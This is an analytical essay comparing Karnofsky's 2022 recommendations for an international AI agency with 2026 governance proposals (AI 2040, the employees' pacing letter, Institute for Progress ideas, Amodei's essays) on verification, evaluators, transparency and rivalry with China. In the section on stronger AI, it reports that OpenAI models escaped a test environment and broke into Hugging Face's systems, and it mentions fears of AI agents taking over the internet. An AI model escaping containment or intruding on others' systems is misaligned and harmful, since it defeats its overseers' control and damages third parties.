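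The dispute between the United States and China over chips could make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. This may slow Chinese companies for now, but it gives China a strong reason to build more of its own chips. Both plans rely on AI chips being made in only a few factories, as they are today, and inspectors would have more to find if China built a large supply chain of its own before it agreed to let them in.

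## How the recommendations changed and why

Karnofsky finished his 2022 analysis with advice for the real world, where neither Magma nor the IAIA existed. He thought that work towards something like the IAIA should arguably have begun already, but he didn't want anyone to push for an actual regulator yet. He wanted people to work out how an agency could monitor AI projects around the world and tell whether a system was dangerous. He also wanted some of them to practise gathering information from several AI companies and turning it into advice that companies and governments would both trust. He doubted that giving a body legal powers in particular countries would help until this work was further along.

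He was similarly cautious about drastic government action. He thought governments might one day have to regulate AI heavily, but doubted that doing so in 2022 would be productive. Without campaigning for such measures, people could still make a later change of policy easier by studying the arguments on both sides, working out the details, and helping experts find jobs in governments and think tanks.

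For AI companies, he recommended extremely strong security, probably including staff who try to break through the company's own defences. He wanted companies to build relationships with officials and competitors early, so they would know whom to approach if transformative AI seemed close. He also wanted them to share information selectively, which would require legal arrangements for telling trusted competitors things they kept from the public, and internal rules for keeping exciting new capabilities quiet, because excitement attracts careless developers.

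A regulator in 2022 would have had few tests and few people who could run them, which is a good reason to prepare first. But preparation only helps if somebody notices when it is time to act, and Karnofsky did not say what the signal would be.

### Four proposals from 2026

By 2026 several groups wanted governments to do much more. In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence.

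Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI. They didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later.

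The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, then examined the letter's argument. It found good evidence that AI companies are automating more of their own research, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous this is. It also found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a definition under which experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into making AI safer or putting existing models to use. The institute made 23 recommendations to prepare for this.

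In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
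3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The table compares three of these proposals with Karnofsky's advice. It leaves out the employees' letter, which is too short to cover most of the points.

| | Karnofsky in 2022 | AI Futures Project | Institute for Progress | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Mostly AI companies, and people preparing for an agency | The American and Chinese governments | Congress and named federal agencies | AI companies, then governments |
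| When the state should act | Later, after preparation | Before superintelligence, which the story would otherwise reach in 2030 | Prepare now, and discourage risky research if it crosses a threshold | Now, by requiring evaluators and helping companies coordinate |
| Who secures model weights | The company | Data centres that both powers can audit | Security agencies help to write guidelines and try them out in a government facility | Companies, with stronger protection against theft |
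| What information people share | Safety findings widely, riskier findings with careful developers | All research, but not the weights | Public information on the trends and risks of automated research | Evaluators see roughly what employees see |
| What verification to build now | Methods for monitoring projects and judging danger | A register of chips and a system of inspections | Test equipment, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre | Evaluators inside each company |
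| Who checks the overseers | Nobody in particular | Other governments, and outsiders who can read the research | Reformers avoid creating agencies that officials could easily misuse | Companies and evaluators answer to government rules |

### Who should act, and when

Karnofsky's readers could follow most of his advice without waiting for the government to act, whereas the Institute for Progress addresses most of its recommendations to public bodies. It wants Congress, for example, to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Companies remain important, since Amodei still starts with a step a company can take alone, and the letter came from the companies' own staff.

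The employees turned to the government because of inaction risk. Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral party to confirm that everyone is slowing down and to hold them all to the same rules, which was the job the IAIA had in the 2022 plan.

The 2026 proposals differ on how soon governments should restrict research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which sets out the Institute for Progress's ideas, Fist, Khan and colleagues said they weren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweighed the drawbacks. They therefore chose measures, such as better cybersecurity, that would have little downside or would help with other problems if research automation turned out to be harmless.

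Amodei asked for more as the year went on. In June he called for compulsory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), added a speed limit to prevent AI from designing its successors without human involvement. One version would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.

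The AI Futures Project thought this was too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland also estimated that the waiting period, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary trial of a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout. The delays are modest partly because a company can keep using its older models for research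 while it waits. These are middle estimates from the project's own model, with wide ranges around them, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

### Security, verification and the overseers

The later authors agree most closely with Karnofsky on security. Like him, they want companies to guard their models well, but they are less willing to leave the job to the companies. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing model weights, which would give it fuller access to American models than the US government has. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models.

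Recommendations on verification have also become more practical. Karnofsky wanted people to work out how monitoring could function, while the Institute for Progress wants them to build and test equipment. It proposes a consortium of CAISI and industry that would set up testbeds for AI hardware and arrange construction of a data centre whose operations outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would also develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its help. This would be useful if China refused inspections, and would help catch cheating if it accepted them.

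Some limits would still be very hard to verify. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, notes that Amodei's speed limit is modelled on arms control, but that satellites, which can count missiles, can't measure how fast an AI improves itself. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a strong objection to remote monitoring but a weaker one to on-site inspectors or evaluators.

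Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but can't fine anyone. Amodei's full proposal partly answers this objection, because he called on governments to require the evaluators from the start, and his November essay proposes letting the government block dangerous models.

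Access for evaluators is another difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit them, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access an employee has. Even without any misconduct, the companies have a reason to limit access because they have trade secrets to protect.

The 2026 authors pay more attention than Karnofsky did to the danger that an overseer will misuse its power. The Institute for Progress rejects any measure creating a regulator that officials could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a clear procedure, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring risk is so weak. He still supports the power to block models,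 because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

### From selective sharing to total transparency

*AI 2040* reverses Karnofsky's advice most sharply. He wanted companies to choose carefully whom they told about their research, while the AI Futures Project wants them to show it to everyone.

Karnofsky's reason was that the same information can make one developer safer and another more dangerous. Even a careless developer might fix its training after learning where misaligned goals tend to come from, so he wanted companies to share such findings widely. But a careless developer who obtained the weights of a powerful, misaligned model could deploy it with little further work. Much information is harder to classify, because research on how to avoid misaligned AI often also explains how to build powerful AI, and evidence that AI is dangerous often also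 shows how capable it is. Karnofsky wanted companies and the IAIA to judge these cases individually and sometimes tell only careful developers. He left open who would decide which developers were careful.

*AI 2040* would replace these judgements with a simple rule. Anyone could see nearly everything that an AI company's researchers can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders could also run the same experiments. Weights and customers' data would remain secret, and even the company's own researchers could not copy the weights. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo explains that outside groups could then "check the AI company's homework".

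METR's experience shows why this might help. When METR prepared a report on the risks at several AI companies, it could ask only questions with an obvious connection to misaligned AI, so it could not ask a company to describe its training in detail and follow up on anything surprising. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material. In one exercise inside a company, one METR employee spent three weeks keeping his findings from his own manager. If the research had been public, many more scientists could have looked for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

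Public research would also make rules easier to enforce. Inspectors who see only part of a project need precise rules, because they have to know exactly what to look for. If everyone can see the whole project, a competitor's researchers, who have the expertise and the motive, can point out that a company is breaking the spirit of a rule. Openness would also make it harder for a company to give its AI a secret loyalty.

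Another of Kokotajlo's reasons concerns power. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, he contrasts transparency with rival projects that keep their research secret to stay ahead. In *AI 2040*, dozens of companies around the world use the published research to catch up with the leaders, so no company or country has a large lead. Karnofsky wanted careful developers to keep such a lead because he hoped they would use the extra time to make their systems safe.

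The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different levels of control over AI chips. Karnofsky could not count on anyone controlling who had the chips, so publishing a method for building powerful AI might have let a careless company use it the next month. In *AI 2040*, governments know where nearly all the chips are and can forbid dangerous uses, so a company that read about the method would struggle to use it on a large scale without permission. The publication rule makes sense as part of an international deal, but a company that published all its research today, with no controls on chips, would create the danger that worried Karnofsky.

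Even with the deal, *AI 2040* does not try to stop the spread of a method efficient enough to work on a few hidden chips once researchers have found it. The plan would also destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. Companies that already hesitate to show everything to a few evaluators would strongly oppose making it public.

The other proposals from 2026 are closer to Karnofsky on this point. Amodei's evaluators would see a great deal, but they are a small, trusted group, and Amodei also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the answers of a better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish information about the risks of automated research and the government to help them protect their models. The AI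 Futures Project proposes total transparency to address the problem of trust between companies and countries, but other authors who want governments to act have not adopted it.

### Did the change of actor cause the other changes?

The later plans give states much of the work that Karnofsky gave to Magma and the IAIA, and their other recommendations also differ from his. The change of actor does not seem to explain the other differences, because authors who kept the same main actor gave substantially different advice, and authors who chose governments do not broadly agree with one another.

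Amodei is the best example of someone who changed his advice but still relies on the same actor to carry it out. He ran the same AI company in 2023 and 2026, and his plan still begins with what the company can do. Yet he thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense then, while slowing down makes sense now. He says the earlier models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

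Authors who rely on governments also disagree a good deal, so choosing a government as the main actor evidently doesn't determine most of the recommendations. *AI 2040* would publish AI research, whereas the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban much of it. The Institute for Progress wants to extend America's lead over China, while the AI Futures Project would give most of that lead away.

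The change of actor explains some of the new methods. A private agency can't control chip exports or send inspectors into another country's data centres. Total transparency is the clearest example, because it seems unsafe without control over chips, which only governments can provide. Karnofsky's reputation-based agency could not have offered the same protection, although a treaty-backed version might have.

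#### Stronger AI and shorter timelines

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. He believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it now helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His own account is stronger evidence that these events changed his mind than their timing alone would be.

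His account isn't conclusive, however. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own measurements suggest faster progress since its Mythos models, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. Amodei also has a commercial interest in a coordinated slowdown, which would suit a company already in the lead. Karpf points out that Amodei has not delayed Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public despite his fears. Amodei may be sincere, but the strength of the technology may not be his only reason.

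Stronger AI may also have caused the change of actor. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have always taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and that AI is now one of them. The change in American policy after Mythos fits this account. If Leicht is right, dangerous models both brought governments in and made stricter recommendations seem reasonable, so the two changes would have occurred together even if neither caused the other.

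Shorter timelines explain why people now want action sooner. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR projects that AI could automate more than 99% of the tasks involved by 2032. Karnofsky advised preparing before creating a regulator. Someone who followed that advice for four years, then saw capable testers at work and powerful AI approaching, could reasonably start asking for a regulator without having changed their views.

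But people who expect short timelines don't always turn to governments. Greenblatt and Clymer both thought there might be little time, and both focused mostly on what AI companies could do. Governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If AI is only a year or two away from doing its own research, a plan that depends on Congress or a treaty may come too late.

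#### Rivalry with China

Rivalry with China is a good explanation for why the later plans need states. A company can't negotiate arms control or restrict another country's supply of chips. But people draw opposite recommendations from it. Anthropic, in a paper about 2028, argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. The AI Futures Project expects a safe slowdown to take many years, much longer than the American lead, and concludes that America needs a deal.

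Amodei tries to combine the two approaches. According to the New Indian Express, he describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, but he also wants tighter controls on chips. The article tests this against a mathematical model of a race between two players, which researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute developed. The result depends on four things:

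- how far ahead the leader is
- how much the winner gains
- how bad it would be to lose control of the technology
- how sure the players are that there is anything to win

Depending on these values, both players may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also pause while the laggard hurries to overtake it. According to the article, this is the situation Amodei expects with China. In the model, the laggard stops hurrying when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is roughly right, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing might do more to bring about a slowdown than export controls would. But the model leaves out much of real politics, and limiting China's chips could still give America more time even if it did not change China's intentions.

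The first reactions to Amodei's September essay were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Several heads of AI companies supported the proposal, so in this case the companies were more willing to slow down than the governments that would have to coordinate them.

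#### Public attention

Karnofsky thought in 2022 that some government action might be necessary one day but would not be productive yet. Public opinion affects that judgement. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans now want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a Trump veto, but Wiblin thinks popular measures, such as whistleblower protection, could attract support from both parties.

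Public attention is a less likely cause of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project published it in the week after 4 July, before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face and months before the elections. Kokotajlo also told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. Karnofsky and the Institute for Progress took more account of what governments might accept. Karnofsky's advice was therefore modest and the AI Futures Project's plan ambitious partly because they had different views of what a recommendation was for.

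#### Forecasts, plans and advice for today

A careless comparison can also overstate the change. The committee in *AI 2027* is part of a forecast, so it is not evidence of how recommendations changed. The advice in *AI 2040* is for two cooperative governments acting over many years, whereas Karnofsky's 2022 advice was for people who had no such governments to work with.

It is fairer to compare Karnofsky's 2022 advice with what later authors wanted people to do immediately. By that comparison, the Institute for Progress and the employees' letter differ from him much less. Both mainly recommend building the tools and expertise that would let governments slow AI down later, which is close to what he meant by laying groundwork. The institute's version of pacing also resembles the if-then commitments he proposed in 2024. Lifland's call for an immediate pause in AI research still clearly breaks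 with the 2022 advice.

Choosing short-term policies also remains difficult. Shortly before *AI 2040* appeared, the AI Futures Project published Marsh's guest post *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Marsh found that some policies looked excellent until he traced their effects through a detailed scenario. Karnofsky had started nearcasting because of much the same problem.

### Links between the authors

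The 2022 analysis already left last-resort measures to governments. The later plans bring them in much earlier and give them routine work, such as registering chips and testing models.

Karnofsky thanked two of the later authors, Kokotajlo and Soares, for detailed comments on the draft that introduced the IAIA. Kokotajlo, who went on to lead *AI 2027* and co-write *AI 2040*, therefore knew about the idea of an independent agency several years before he published a plan that relied on governments. But his comments don't show that the draft influenced him, and he may already have held his own views on governments.

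Lifland provides a clearer link because he and Siegmann wrote the follow-up to Karnofsky's alignment nearcast, and he later co-authored both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The later authors most clearly connected to the 2022 nearcasts took up Magma and its problems but not the IAIA, which has no role in either that follow-up or Clymer's plan for Magma.
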